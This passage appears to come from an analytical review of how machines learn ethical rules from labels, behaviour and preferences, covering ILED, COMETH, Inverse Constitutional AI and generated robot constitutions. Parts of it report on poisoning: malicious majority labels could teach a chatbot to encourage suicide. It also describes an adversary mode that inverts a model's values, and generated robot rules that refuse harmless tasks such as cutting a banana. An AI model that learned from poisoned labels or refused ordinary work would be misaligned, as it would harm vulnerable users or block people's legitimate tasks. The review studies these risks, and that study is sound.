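XHAIL has to relearn all its rules from the whole set of examples whenever a new one arrives, and it scales poorly to large sets. Dyoub and colleagues therefore moved to ILED, an incremental system that keeps its current rules and revises them when a new example doesn't fit them. They show how ILED could learn the rule about certificates from five replies.

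| Reply about | Health claim? | Certificate? | Label | What is unethical, after this reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a hair-removal product | yes | no | unethical | every reply |
| a slimming product | yes | no | unethical | unchanged |
| a second slimming product | no | yes | not unethical | a reply without a certificate |
| a third slimming product | yes | yes | not unethical | unchanged |
| a second hair-removal product | no | no | not unethical | a reply that makes a claim without a certificate |

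After the first reply, ILED builds the most specific rule, "a reply is unethical if it makes a claim and has no certificate". It stores this rule but uses the shortest version, which has no conditions and so classifies every reply as unethical. The third reply contradicts the short version, so ILED adds one condition from the stored rule. The fifth reply forces it to add the other. Because the stored rule keeps what mattered about the first reply, ILED can correct the short version without learning everything again.

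ILED could just as well have added the condition "makes a claim" after the third reply, since that reply makes no claim. It would then have had to add the certificate condition after the fourth reply, and the final rule would have been the same.

*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* contains a longer example, in which the program may define "unethical" only in terms of missing evidence, false beliefs and exploited emotions.

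| Case | What the trainer recorded about the reply | Label | What is unethical, after this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence | unethical | every reply |
| 2 | has supporting evidence | not unethical | a reply that lacks evidence |
| 3 | tells customers they'll become fat without the product; exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | unchanged |
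| 4 | exploits emotions, but spreads no false belief | not unethical | a reply that lacks evidence, or one that spreads a false belief |
| 5 | neither exploits emotions nor spreads a false belief | not unethical | unchanged |
| 6 | exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | a reply that lacks evidence, or one that both spreads a false belief and exploits emotions |

The program starts with a rule that is far too broad, narrows it, and then adds a second rule for a different kind of wrong. But some of these steps don't follow. The trainer recorded nothing about evidence in cases 3, 4 and 5. If no record means no evidence, the rule from case 2 covers case 3, as it should, but it also covers cases 4 and 5, which are acceptable. Otherwise, the rule misses case 3, and the program should have added a second rule immediately.

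The change in case 6 is even odder, because the rule about false beliefs already covered the case and none of the acceptable replies spreads a false belief, so the rule didn't need narrowing. Under the narrower rule, a reply that spreads a false belief is no longer unethical if it does so calmly and has some evidence to cite. These oddities may be errors in the published table rather than faults in ILED.

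The labels also don't quite match Dyoub and colleagues' own ban on manipulating customers through fear or sadness, since the trainer accepts case 4, which exploits emotions. Perhaps they had a milder appeal to emotion in mind for case 4, but "exploits emotions" is the only condition available to describe either kind of appeal.

For the actual run, they stored "a small set of examples" in a database and had ILED learn from it incrementally. They don't say how many examples they used or report any results on new replies, and they leave testing in a real chat for future work.

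### Putting the learned rules to work

Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues built a prototype that monitors a customer-service chat (*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, 2021). One component extracts each reply, a second translates simple sentences into ASP facts, and a third applies the rules and displays the verdict with its justification. If the rules give no verdict, a human expert labels the reply and supplies the relevant information. ILED then learns a new rule, and the system evaluates the reply again.

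The demonstration uses the rule about slogans. A customer asks about a product's features, and the reply is that the product is environmentally friendly. The background knowledge lists "environmentally friendly" as a sensitive slogan. Nobody has recorded the slogan as relevant, so the system assumes that it isn't and derives that the reply is unethical. If somebody records the slogan as relevant, the system no longer derives this.

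The demonstration also shows what can go wrong. The customer asked about the product's features, and being environmentally friendly is arguably one of them. The system finds the reply unethical only because the program contains no fact stating that environmental friendliness is relevant. Negation as failure works well when the program's records are nearly complete, as with a timetable, where a train that isn't listed almost certainly doesn't run. Records of what is relevant to a conversation are never that complete.

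Designers also have to choose what the program does when it has no rule for a reply. The 2021 system consults the expert if it can derive neither "ethical" nor "unethical". If it included the 2020 rule that a reply is ethical unless it is unethical, it would always derive one or the other, so it would never consult the expert and would accept unethical replies that no learned rule covers. Without that rule, it would have to ask about every harmless reply that no learned rule classifies as ethical, which could keep the expert very busy.

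Dyoub and colleagues tested the prototype with "a very small set of examples". They attribute this to a lack of data and have set up a website to collect unethical scenarios. They say they could prove the system correct once someone has specified what moral customer service is, but that it remains an open question whether the learned rules are complete.

In the most recent work in this line, a review titled *Towards practical ethics for AI*, Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues (2026) suggest that moral norms could emerge from reasoning about particular situations in different domains and change over time. They also propose a modular framework that derives practical rules from experience, and illustrate it with a couple of medical case studies.

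An earlier paper from the group, *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior Under the Supervision of an Ethical Teacher* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022), illustrates what experience can mean here with two cases involving Hal, a robot in a care home, and its human teacher, Robin. In the first, a resident called Carla asks Hal to take insulin for her from another resident, Dave. Hal asks Robin, who points out that Dave may be diabetic. The program learns from six annotated situations, three of them unethical, that taking a person's insulin is unethical unless the records show that the person isn't diabetic. In the second case, Dave wants to leave his room for a coffee during the COVID-19 pandemic. The program learns, again from six situations, that helping a resident go out is unethical if the resident has tested positive.

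These two rules treat missing information in opposite ways. If Hal knows nothing about Dave's health, it mustn't take the insulin, but it may take Dave to the bar. The insulin rule is cautious by default, while the virus rule is permissive, even though an infected resident who hasn't been tested could endanger the whole home. The program didn't weigh the two risks. The defaults differ because people recorded who was *not* diabetic for the insulin rule and who *was* positive for the virus rule.

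The insulin rule also has no condition for Dave's consent or for how urgently Carla needs the insulin, because the only permitted condition was whether the owner is diabetic. The second rule requires a positive test result at the time of going out. Another resident, Sara, tested positive two days ago and wants to go to the gym. Dyoub and colleagues have Hal use the rule to refuse, but this requires another part of the program to carry the result forward from one day to the next, and eventually stop doing so. Dyoub and colleagues report no test on situations outside the twelve.

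### Learning from conduct instead of verdicts

All of these systems learn from examples that somebody has labelled as right or wrong. Because labels are scarce and records of people's behaviour are plentiful, several researchers have tried to learn norms from behaviour, or from the choices people make while using a system.

*Normative design using inductive learning* (Corapi and colleagues, 2011) stays closest to the labelled approach. The program starts from existing norms written in ASP and from traces, which are sequences of events that could occur under those norms. A designer labels each trace with the outcome the norms ought to produce, and the program looks for changes to the norms that would produce those outcomes. Suppose a file-sharing service forbids members from downloading a second file until they have uploaded one. The designer might add a trace in which a member's connection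 fails during the upload, and label the next download as permitted. The program could then propose an exception for failed connections. The test is whether the revised norms fit the designer's labels, so it can't reveal a mistake in the labels.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, do without labels. The input is a set of demonstrations, each a record of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. The output is a formula in *linear temporal logic*, which extends ordinary logic with four operators. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (2018) defines them:

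- **X** *p*: *p* is true at the next step
- **G** *p*: *p* is true now and at every later step
- **F** *p*: *p* is true now or at some later step
- *p* **U** *q*: *p* stays true until *q* is true

The temporal logic formula **G**(borrowed → **F** returned) requires an agent to eventually return whatever it borrows. Learning such formulas from behaviour is less common than *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that the demonstrator seems to be maximising. That reward usually depends only on the present state and action. If the state doesn't record who owns a tool, the reward can't distinguish an agent holding its own tool from one holding a borrowed tool that it should have returned yesterday.

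Kasenberg and Scheutz score formulas by a "violation cost", which measures how badly the demonstrations violate them. One version uses what actually happened, and another uses what the agent expected to happen. The two would differ if, for example, a robot carried a glass carefully but dropped it anyway. A formula that forbids nothing is never violated, so the search has other objectives besides low violation cost. It uses genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the better ones. Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in two simple domains.

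Norms can also conflict, and then an agent has to know which matters more. In their earlier work, Kasenberg and Scheutz had the designer give each norm a weight, so that the agent could satisfy the norms as well as possible. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, they learn the weights from demonstrations, choosing weights that imply behaviour as close as possible to what was observed. If someone breaks a promise in order to help at an accident, for example, that is evidence that helping weighs more. These weights also supply the part missing from Ross's theory, but they are learned from conduct instead of ethicists' verdicts.

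*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) compared norm learning with inverse reinforcement learning on demonstrators governed by explicit norms in temporal logic and on demonstrators maximising a reward. This is a fair test of which method suits which demonstrator. But a method that recovers the norms behind someone's behaviour would recover bad norms as accurately as good ones.

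Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023), in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, learn from choices that a user makes in difficult situations. In their simulation, each agent manages the energy of a building, drawing on its own battery, a local grid and the national grid. It has four objectives: the inhabitants' well-being, affordability, equity between buildings, and environmental sustainability. During a first phase of 10,000 steps, the agents explore which actions serve which objectives. After that, the program goes through the following steps in each situation:

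1. It calculates how well each action satisfies each objective, as a share of what a perfect action would achieve.
2. It compares these shares with thresholds that the user has set, such as "at least 60% for ecology and well-being, or 80% for ecology and 50% for well-being".
3. If some action meets the thresholds, the program takes it without asking.
4. If no action does, the situation is a dilemma. The program checks whether the user has already settled a similar one, and otherwise shows the user a few options.
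5. The user picks an action and defines a *context*, a range for each of the 11 measurements that describe the situation. Whenever a later dilemma falls within all these ranges, the program repeats the action.

The learned rule therefore has the form "in a dilemma, if every measurement lies between these bounds, do this". Suppose the user has set the thresholds above and only two actions are available, one with 85% for ecology and 40% for well-being, the other with 55% and 90%. Neither meets both thresholds, so the program treats the situation as a dilemma and asks the user what to do. If the user had accepted 55% for ecology, the second action would have met both thresholds and the program would not have asked, so the thresholds determine which conflicts the user is told about.

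One of the three researchers played the user in the test and had to define 42 contexts over 10,000 steps, mostly near the beginning. The program cut the options from 45 to an average of four. It first removed actions that were no better than another on any objective and worse on at least one, then removed near-duplicates. The method saves the user work, but Chaput and colleagues say that studies with several non-expert users are still needed. They also didn't measure whether a user would stand by an old choice when the program repeats it in a new situation.

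The user can also only choose from actions the agents have discovered. When Chaput and colleagues tried 20 weightings of the objectives, all of them scored only about 0.2 out of 1 on sustainability. They suspect that the agents hadn't explored enough. A user who cares about the environment may therefore get four options that are all bad for it, and the program will record the choice as a preference.

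### When common conduct is wrong

Learning from conduct assumes that people mostly do what they should. If most of a company's sales staff boast about irrelevant environmental merits, a program trained only on their chat transcripts would learn that this is how to sell, whereas a program trained on a supervisor's labels would learn that it is unethical. Similarly, if drivers regularly exceed the speed limit to arrive on time, a program that infers weights from their driving will give punctuality more weight than the limit, which correctly describes those drivers.

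Prohibitions are also hard to learn from what people don't do. If nobody in the demonstrations ever opens a certain door, opening it may be forbidden, but the door may also be locked or have nothing behind it. One labelled example could show whether opening the door is forbidden, which many more demonstrations of the same kind might not do.

Choices in dilemmas are better evidence than habits, because the user sees the alternatives and knows that something is at stake. But the user may also benefit from the choice. Someone who picks the warmest option for their own building every cold evening teaches the program to put comfort before equity, and the neighbours who get less energy as a result have no say. Chaput and colleagues let users set the thresholds because they regard humans as the "source of truth" for ethics, but this doesn't settle what to do when the humans disagree.

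Labels from many people can still conflict. In *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts*, Wang, Li and Bao (2024) imagine a mental-health chatbot that learns from people's suggestions about how to answer a teenager who says they are sad and want to die. Some people suggest restraining the teenager, and others maliciously suggest encouragement. ILED fails on such data because no rule set can be complete and consistent when the same case has opposite labels. GenEth would ask its ethicist to resolve the contradiction. Wang and colleagues' program instead scores each rule by the number of examples that support it minus the number that conflict with it, and keeps the rule with the higher score.

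This amounts to a majority vote. If two people suggest restraint and one suggests encouragement, restraint scores 2 − 1 = 1 and encouragement scores 1 − 2 = −1. If two of the three are malicious, the program learns to encourage suicide. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the program kept the rule for restraint. They took this as confirmation that it learns ethical rules, because the rule agrees with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction.

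They also tested the scoring on 1,000 examples from a collection of annotated events, such as people meeting or fighting, after corrupting some of the labels. On the held-out tenth of the data, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.933 with 0.1% of the labels corrupted and 0.664 with 1%. So even a few bad labels may do considerable damage. These errors were random, whereas malicious advisers, or a whole sales team with the same bad habit, would all push the rule in the same direction.

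In the chatbot experiment, the only safeguard against a malicious majority is the comparison with Asimov's laws, which people wrote by hand. Dyoub and colleagues want a similar safeguard, with ethicists approving by consensus any rules that a program generates. Almost any ethicist would immediately reject the wrong rule in the case of the suicidal teenager, but consensus would be harder to reach on whether a salesperson may warn a customer about a competitor's materials.

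## How do language models write principles from people's choices?

A language model can read a case written as ordinary text, whereas MedEthEx and ILED need somebody to turn it into scores or facts first. For example, a case can be a question with two possible answers and a record of which answer somebody preferred. A rule can also be an ordinary sentence, such as "select the more polite output". The language model both proposes these rules and applies them.

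Developers gave language models hand-written principles before anyone learned such principles from data. In constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, a model uses a list of these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and developers train it on the rewritten answers. A model then uses the same principles to pick the better of two answers, and these picks replace human choices in a further round of training.

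### From choices to a constitution

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) look for a list of principles that would explain people's choices. Their data are *pairwise preferences*, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer an annotator preferred. Developers use such data to train and rank models, but the data usually don't include the annotators' reasons.

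Let *p*ₒ be the recorded choices, and *p*(*c*) the choices that a language model makes when its instructions contain the constitution *c*. The task is to find the *c* that gives the highest value of

agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*(*c*)), with at most *n* principles in *c*

where agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. On pairs that the program didn't learn from, this percentage is the *reconstruction accuracy*. Unlike a GenEth principle, a constitution may get many training cases wrong and still be the best list of its length. The limit *n* forces the principles to be general. Without it, the list could contain a separate principle for every pair.

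The program searches for a good constitution in five steps:

1. **Generating.** For each pair, a language model reads both answers and the recorded choice, and proposes several principles that might explain it.
2. **Clustering.** The program converts each principle into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups principles whose numbers are close.
3. **Sampling.** It picks one principle at random from each group, which removes most duplicates.
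4. **Testing.** For every remaining principle and every pair, the language model votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as not relevant. The program counts how many votes match the recorded choices.
5. **Filtering.** It discards principles that don't help, and any principle with a coverage below 10%. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*.

Wang and colleagues ranked their logical rules by the same subtraction. This method favours broad principles over reliable ones. For example, a principle that covers 900 pairs and is right on 55% of them scores 495 − 405 = 90, while one that covers 100 pairs and is right on 90% of them scores only 90 − 10 = 80.

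The 10% cut-off removes principles that are too specific to generalise, but it can also remove important ones. If five of the 1,000 prompts ask for help with poisoning somebody, a principle against helping applies to only 0.5% of the pairs. The program would discard the principle even if it predicted all five choices correctly.

A language model can easily suggest why somebody might have preferred an answer, but most of the method's success depends on testing those suggestions against other choices and filtering them. When Findeis and colleagues left out these two steps, agreement fell on every dataset, and it was no better than guessing on data that went against the language model's own preferences.

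### Known principles and reversed choices

Findeis and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover principles they had chosen themselves. They made three datasets, each with three principles and ten pairs of answers per principle. In one, the winning answers favoured cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. In another, the truthful, helpful or polite answer won. The third reversed those choices, so the false, useless or rude answer won.

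They then compared two ways of using the same model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The *default annotator* simply picks the better answer, while the *constitutional annotator* follows the learned principles. The constitution clearly raised agreement for the arbitrary tastes and the reversed choices. It had little room to improve agreement for truthfulness, helpfulness and politeness, because the model already picked such answers. The learned principles often closely matched the original ones. But this was an easy test, because each pair illustrated a single principle and the model judged the same 30 pairs that the program had learned from.

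Findeis and colleagues ran a harder test on AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. In each of six runs, they learned a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. When the majority's choices were left as recorded, the constitutional annotator did about as well as the default one. This shows little about the principles, because the model would have agreed with most of the choices without them.

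The researchers therefore reversed every choice and started again. GPT-4o, a stronger model, matched 66% of the test choices when it used the learned constitution, compared with 27% for the default annotator. With 324 training pairs and 324 test pairs, the figures were 61% and 34%. The model must have followed the principles to some extent, because its own preferences favored the opposite choices.

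But simply reversing the default annotator's picks would have predicted the reversed choices better than the constitutions did, matching about 73% of them in the smaller test and 66% in the larger one. However, the program had to work out from examples alone that the choices went against the model's preferences.

The test also showed that constitutions work better for some models than others. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed choices, even with constitutions that GPT-4o had written and used successfully. Models from Anthropic's Claude family did better. The results also depend on how the principles are combined. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that a language-model judge and a majority vote over the same principles agreed only 73% of the time.

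### What people's preferences are about

Most of these choices have little to do with ethics. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs of answers, picked out the ones that looked like biases, and tested them on about 13,000 more pairs. A principle favouring the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of the pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models, and predicted 57% of those choices correctly. One favouring numbered lists applied to only 12% of the AlpacaEval pairs, but predicted 73% of those choices correctly.

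Annotators may not have followed either principle. Someone who wants more information will often pick the longer answer without caring about length. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show which principle an annotator used, and that quite different constitutions may explain the same choices equally well. The example of the three patients who refused treatment had the same problem, but free text allows far more possible explanations.

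Whether the program finds a moral rule depends partly on what annotators were asked to judge. For one dataset, Anthropic used prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and asked annotators which of two answers was less harmful. Findeis and colleagues learned constitutions from 100 of these comparisons and tested them on 1,000 others, then did the same with a separate dataset about helpfulness. In both cases the constitutions beat the default annotator. Every constitution learned from the harm data included a principle against promoting illegal actions, while those learned from the helpfulness data often concerned tone and engaging the user.

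Different people's choices can also produce different constitutions. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations and opinions about AI, participants from one region rated one model unusually highly, and those from another rated a different model unusually low. The learned principles suggested that the first group liked concise answers, while the second often wanted more detail. Findeis and colleagues had only 30 pairs for one group and 80 for the other, and they tested the constitutions on the same pairs used to learn them, so these are possible explanations rather than established differences between regions.

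### Learning from reasons and stated values

If a choice is compatible with many principles, asking people why they made it should help. In an example from *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), a user complains of having "a flurk in my glooben". One answer asks the user to rephrase this in English. A longer answer names the two words, explains that they are unfamiliar, and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the longer answer and wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. From the choice alone, a language model might infer instead that people like detail.

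Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), produced a constitution of ten principles. Five came from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explain their preferences. A language model rewrote each reason as a general principle, the program grouped similar principles, and the model summarised the five most central ones in each group. The program then scored the summaries by how well they predicted the recorded choices:

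score = correct predictions / (relevant pairs + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that are rarely relevant. A principle that is right on all three of its relevant pairs scores 3/12, or 0.25, while one that is right on 90 of 100 relevant pairs scores 90/109, or about 0.83.

The other five came from PRISM's survey, in which people described the principles an AI should follow whatever its task. Bell and colleagues included these because choices between answers rarely reveal concerns that a model's answers already address. For example, users rarely get the chance to reject vile answers if a model almost never produces them. The program can't score such general principles against recorded choices, so it favoured groups of very similar statements, using similarity as a rough sign of consensus.

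For comparison, Bell and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on the same HelpSteer2 choices without the reasons. The ten principles it produced were almost entirely about presentation, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer." The GCAI list also included principles about being impartial and avoiding false or harmful information.

Of 51 people who saw both constitutions, 41 preferred GCAI's for themselves and 10 preferred the other. When asked which should govern AI for the US population, 40 chose GCAI's and 10 chose the other. On moral grounding, 43 rated GCAI's higher, two rated the other higher, and six rated them equally.

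Only the GCAI constitution drew on the survey of values, so these results don't show that the reasons improved the rules. The survey more likely explains GCAI's success. When participants explained their preferences, all 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons, and words related to safety appeared in 10.7% and 2.5%. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers could learn two constitutions from the same HelpSteer2 pairs, one with the reasons and one without, and compare how well they predict new choices and the reasons people give for them.

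Another 50 people rated individual principles, three from each constitution. Their ratings showed no significant difference between the two sets, either in how much they personally agreed with the principles or in how much they wanted them to govern AI. The average ratings were slightly higher for the principles learned without reasons on all nine questions. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. This may be because hardly anyone objects to a principle about answering clearly, and readers notice that a constitution omits honesty and harm only when they see the whole list, especially next to one that includes them.

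The omission also affected how models behaved. Bell and colleagues used constitutional AI to train one copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on each constitution, then gave both copies 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They counted harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of the answers from the copy trained on the presentation principles and 11% of those from the other copy. During training, a judge compared pairs of answers using one principle drawn at random. If every principle concerns clarity or detail, a clear and detailed answer to a dangerous request can win. Both copies scored nearly the same on tests of general knowledge and social bias. The experiment supports including ethical principles, but again it can't separate the effect of reasons from that of stated values.

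### Amending a robot's rules with counterexamples

An annotator's reason may include the right principle but not its exceptions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for exceptions by inventing situations in which a rule fails.

One method generates rules for robots from photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A model suggests a dangerous change to the scene, such as placing a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator produces the new picture. The model then writes instructions that would be good or bad to follow in that scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One such rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." Another program combines the rules into a constitution, leaving out those that repeat or conflict with earlier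 ones.

The amendment process then takes each rule and goes through three steps:

1. The language model invents a situation that "breaks" the rule.
2. It rewrites the rule to handle that situation.
3. It repeats this until it finds no more such situations, or reaches a set number of passes.

For example, Asimov's First Law, taken literally, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, since surgery involves cutting the patient. The amended law allows the operation because it requires the robot to minimise harm.

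In ILED, a person labels the cases that lead to a revision, but here the language model generates the case, chooses the right action, and writes the exception. If the model is wrong about surgery, the amendment will contain the same mistake. Sermanet and colleagues therefore want people to review a constitution before anyone uses it. Some of their generated rules clearly need review, such as one that forbids the robot to touch door handles without adult supervision. In a live demonstration, their system also objected to cutting a banana on the grounds that it was fragile.

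People labeled the test by judging whether instructions in various situations were undesirable. A language model had to match their judgments by deciding whether each instruction violated the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues ran the test in a normal mode and in an adversary mode, where they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow the constitution strictly. They wanted to find out how much the written rules guide the model when its own values are unreliable.

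| Constitution | Amendment passes | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 0 | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 5 | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 10 | 66,803 | 85.7% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 0 | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
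| Asimov's Three Laws | 5 | 806 | 83.3% | 53.4% | 68.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 10 | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |

Amendment improved the generated rules considerably but made the Three Laws worse, mostly in adversary mode. A likely reason is that an amendment such as "minimise harm" requires the model to weigh good against bad, and the adversary instruction corrupts that judgment. A rule against leaving a fenced area is harder to distort. Sermanet and colleagues similarly argue that short, general constitutions depend heavily on the good sense of the model that applies them.

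It is less clear that the counterexamples caused the improvement, because the amended rules are also much longer. After two passes, the 32 rules had 9,852 characters and averaged 77.9%. A random selection of 128 generated rules, with no amendments and 11,568 characters, had the same average. A better comparison would add the same amount of text to each constitution, with counterexamples in one and more ordinary rules in the other.

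The averages also make constitutions look more useful than they are in normal mode. Without a constitution, the model's answers matched people's on 83.6% of the cases, although it answered a slightly different question, whether the instruction was undesirable. The match rate was 86.3% with only "Do no harm" as the constitution, and 86.7% with 32 rules after five rounds of amendments. The constitution with the highest average, which is nearly 300,000 characters long, had a match rate of 87.7%. The amended rules mostly add protection against a model with corrupted values, which matters for a robot but is different from finding the right exceptions.

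### Learning when people excuse a wrong

Human judgements can also show where a rule has exceptions. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of action: euthanasia, killing to protect someone or something, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and taking part in an illegal protest. Each violates a common rule against killing, deceiving or breaking the law. They asked 101 people to respond to 50 scenarios each with blame, support or a neutral verdict, so about 17 people judged each scenario.

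In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. Of the people who judged it, 17.6% blamed the farmer, 23.5% were neutral and 58.8% supported him. MedEthEx would record a single verdict, or leave the case out because there was no consensus. The new system, COMETH, keeps all three percentages and uses them to find *moral contexts*, which are groups of scenarios that involve the same action and that people judge similarly.

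COMETH works as follows:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its main action, such as "shoots stranger", and the program groups scenarios with similar actions.
2. Within each kind of action, the program compares a scenario's percentages with the average of each existing context. It adds the scenario to the closest context, or starts a new one if none is close enough. It also merges contexts that have become nearly identical.
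3. A language model reads the scenarios in each context and lists five features that they tend to share, without using moral words. It then records which features each scenario has.
4. The program learns a weight for each feature, uses the weights to predict which context a scenario belongs to, and gives that context's most common verdict.

The comparison in step 2 uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how poorly one set of probabilities matches another:

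*D* = Σ *s*ᵣ log(*s*ᵣ / *c*ᵣ)

Here *s*ᵣ is the share of people who gave verdict *r* to the scenario, *c*ᵣ is the corresponding share in the context, and the sum runs over the three verdicts. The farmer's context averages 8.1% blame, 33.2% neutral and 58.7% support. With natural logarithms, *D* is about 0.06. The program adds a scenario to a context if *D* is below 0.12, so the farmer's scenario qualifies.

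The learned weights work like exceptions in a logic program. For euthanasia, the feature "explicit consent only" makes a scenario more likely to belong to a context that people support. But the weights aren't strictly a rule set, because no single condition determines the verdict. A reader has to add up the weights to find out what the program will predict.

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority verdict in about 60% of the scenarios, while language models that read the scenario and gave a verdict directly matched it in about 30%. The 30% figure seems to count many answers in the wrong format as misses. One of the three models, Llama 8B, gave no valid verdict for 20% to 55% of the scenarios, depending on the wording of the instructions. Qwen 80B always gave a valid verdict, so its results give a fairer comparison. The ranges below cover the different instructions Morlat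 and colleagues tried.

| Action | Qwen 80B alone | Qwen 80B within COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| euthanasia | 10–24% | 62–76% |
| killing to protect | 54% | 90–92% |
| stealing | 30–36% | 76–82% |
| illegal protest | 58–68% | 52–56% |
| lying to support someone | 56–60% | 30–40% |
| lying out of self-interest | 42–46% | 26–36% |
| all six | 44–46% | 57–63% |

For this model, COMETH improves the overall result by well under a factor of two. It does much better than the model alone on killing and stealing, but worse on both kinds of lying and on protest.

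Even the improvements don't show that the contexts helped, because COMETH learned from these participants' verdicts on other scenarios about the same action, while Qwen alone was given none of their verdicts. Qwen may have done badly on euthanasia because its default judgments differ from those of the 101 mostly French and Spanish participants. Adding a few of their verdicts to its instructions might have corrected that without any contexts. The test may also be too easy for COMETH. Morlat and colleagues held out two scenarios at a time when they learned the weights, but the language model seems to have been given all the scenarios, already sorted by how people had judged them, before it listed the features.

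Their comparison with K-means, a standard grouping method, is more direct because both methods used the same verdicts. They measured how often a scenario's most common verdict matched that of its group. Both methods averaged 90% over the six actions, K-means with two to four groups per action and COMETH with four to six. COMETH's extra groups separate scenarios that 40% of people condemn from those that 80% condemn, and its groups changed less from run to run. The extra groups show in more detail where people disagree, but they didn't make the majority's verdict easier to predict.

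The quality of the features probably matters more. When Morlat and colleagues replaced the language model's features with ones they had assigned by hand while writing the scenarios, COMETH matched the majority in 90% of the euthanasia cases and 94% of the protest cases, but in only 44% of the cases of killing to protect and 20% of those of lying out of self-interest. The researchers had varied these details deliberately, but for some actions they still missed what affected participants' judgments.

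The language model's features have a different weakness, which is that some describe details missing from the scenario. For a scenario in which a father steals food to feed his starving children, the model correctly recorded "food for family" and "urgent need", but it also added "fruit from stall", "snacks from cafeteria" and "winter essentials". In the farmer's case it recorded "armed attacker", although nothing in the sentence suggests that the stranger had a weapon. A reader who saw that feature in an explanation of the verdict would think people had excused self-defence, when most had supported a man who shot someone for walking towards his barn.

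## What do consistency and coverage measure, and what do they miss?

Anderson and colleagues call a rule set "complete" and "consistent" when it fits its training cases, as MedEthEx's four clauses do. They use the same words for an ethical theory that has an answer for every dilemma and contains no contradictions, which is a much stronger requirement. They also want the theory to be one that people can follow, and its verdicts to agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

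A theory can meet the strong demand and still get cases wrong. Before MedEthEx, the group wrote JEREMY, a program that implements Jeremy Bentham's view that the right action is the one that produces the most net pleasure. For each person affected, the user estimates how pleasant the result would be, from −2 to 2, and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. If two actions tie, both are right. The theory therefore always gives an answer and never contradicts itself.

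Suppose a doctor could save five patients by killing a sixth. If JEREMY's user enters −2 for each death and 2 for each survival, and marks every outcome "very likely", which multiplies its value by 0.8, then killing scores 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4 and refraining scores −6.4, so JEREMY recommends killing. Anderson and colleagues call the theory JEREMY follows consistent and complete, but they say that most ethicists reject it because of cases like this.

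A rule set can also fit its training cases without meeting the strong demand. A list of MedEthEx's four patients and their verdicts would be complete and consistent on those patients, but it would give no answer about a fifth. The two senses of "consistent" overlap on the training cases. Anderson and colleagues add the mirror image of each case as a negative example, so a rule set that is consistent on the training cases can't contradict itself about them, though it can still contradict itself about other cases.

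### Coverage, accuracy and simplicity

Completeness and consistency are all-or-nothing properties of a whole rule set. Clifford and colleagues define two percentages for a single principle. *Coverage* is the share of cases the principle applies to. *Accuracy* is the share of those covered cases on which it gives the recorded judgement, so cases it doesn't cover have no effect on its accuracy.

The ten invented cases below show how one of consistency and coverage can rise while the other falls. The last two columns give each principle's result, or a dash where the principle doesn't apply.

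| Situation | Recorded judgement | "Tell the truth" | "Tell the truth if a lie would cost the listener money" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller knows that a used car's gearbox is failing | tell the buyer | right | right |
| A mechanic has charged for an unnecessary repair | tell the customer | right | right |
| A landlord knows that a flat is very expensive to heat | tell the tenant | right | right |
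| A cashier notices that a customer has paid twice | tell the customer | right | right |
| A teacher asks a student about a copied essay | admit it | right | – |
| A parent asks a child who started a fight | admit it | right | – |
| A friend asks whether you like an ugly present | say yes | wrong | – |
| A violent man asks where his wife is hiding | lie | wrong | – |
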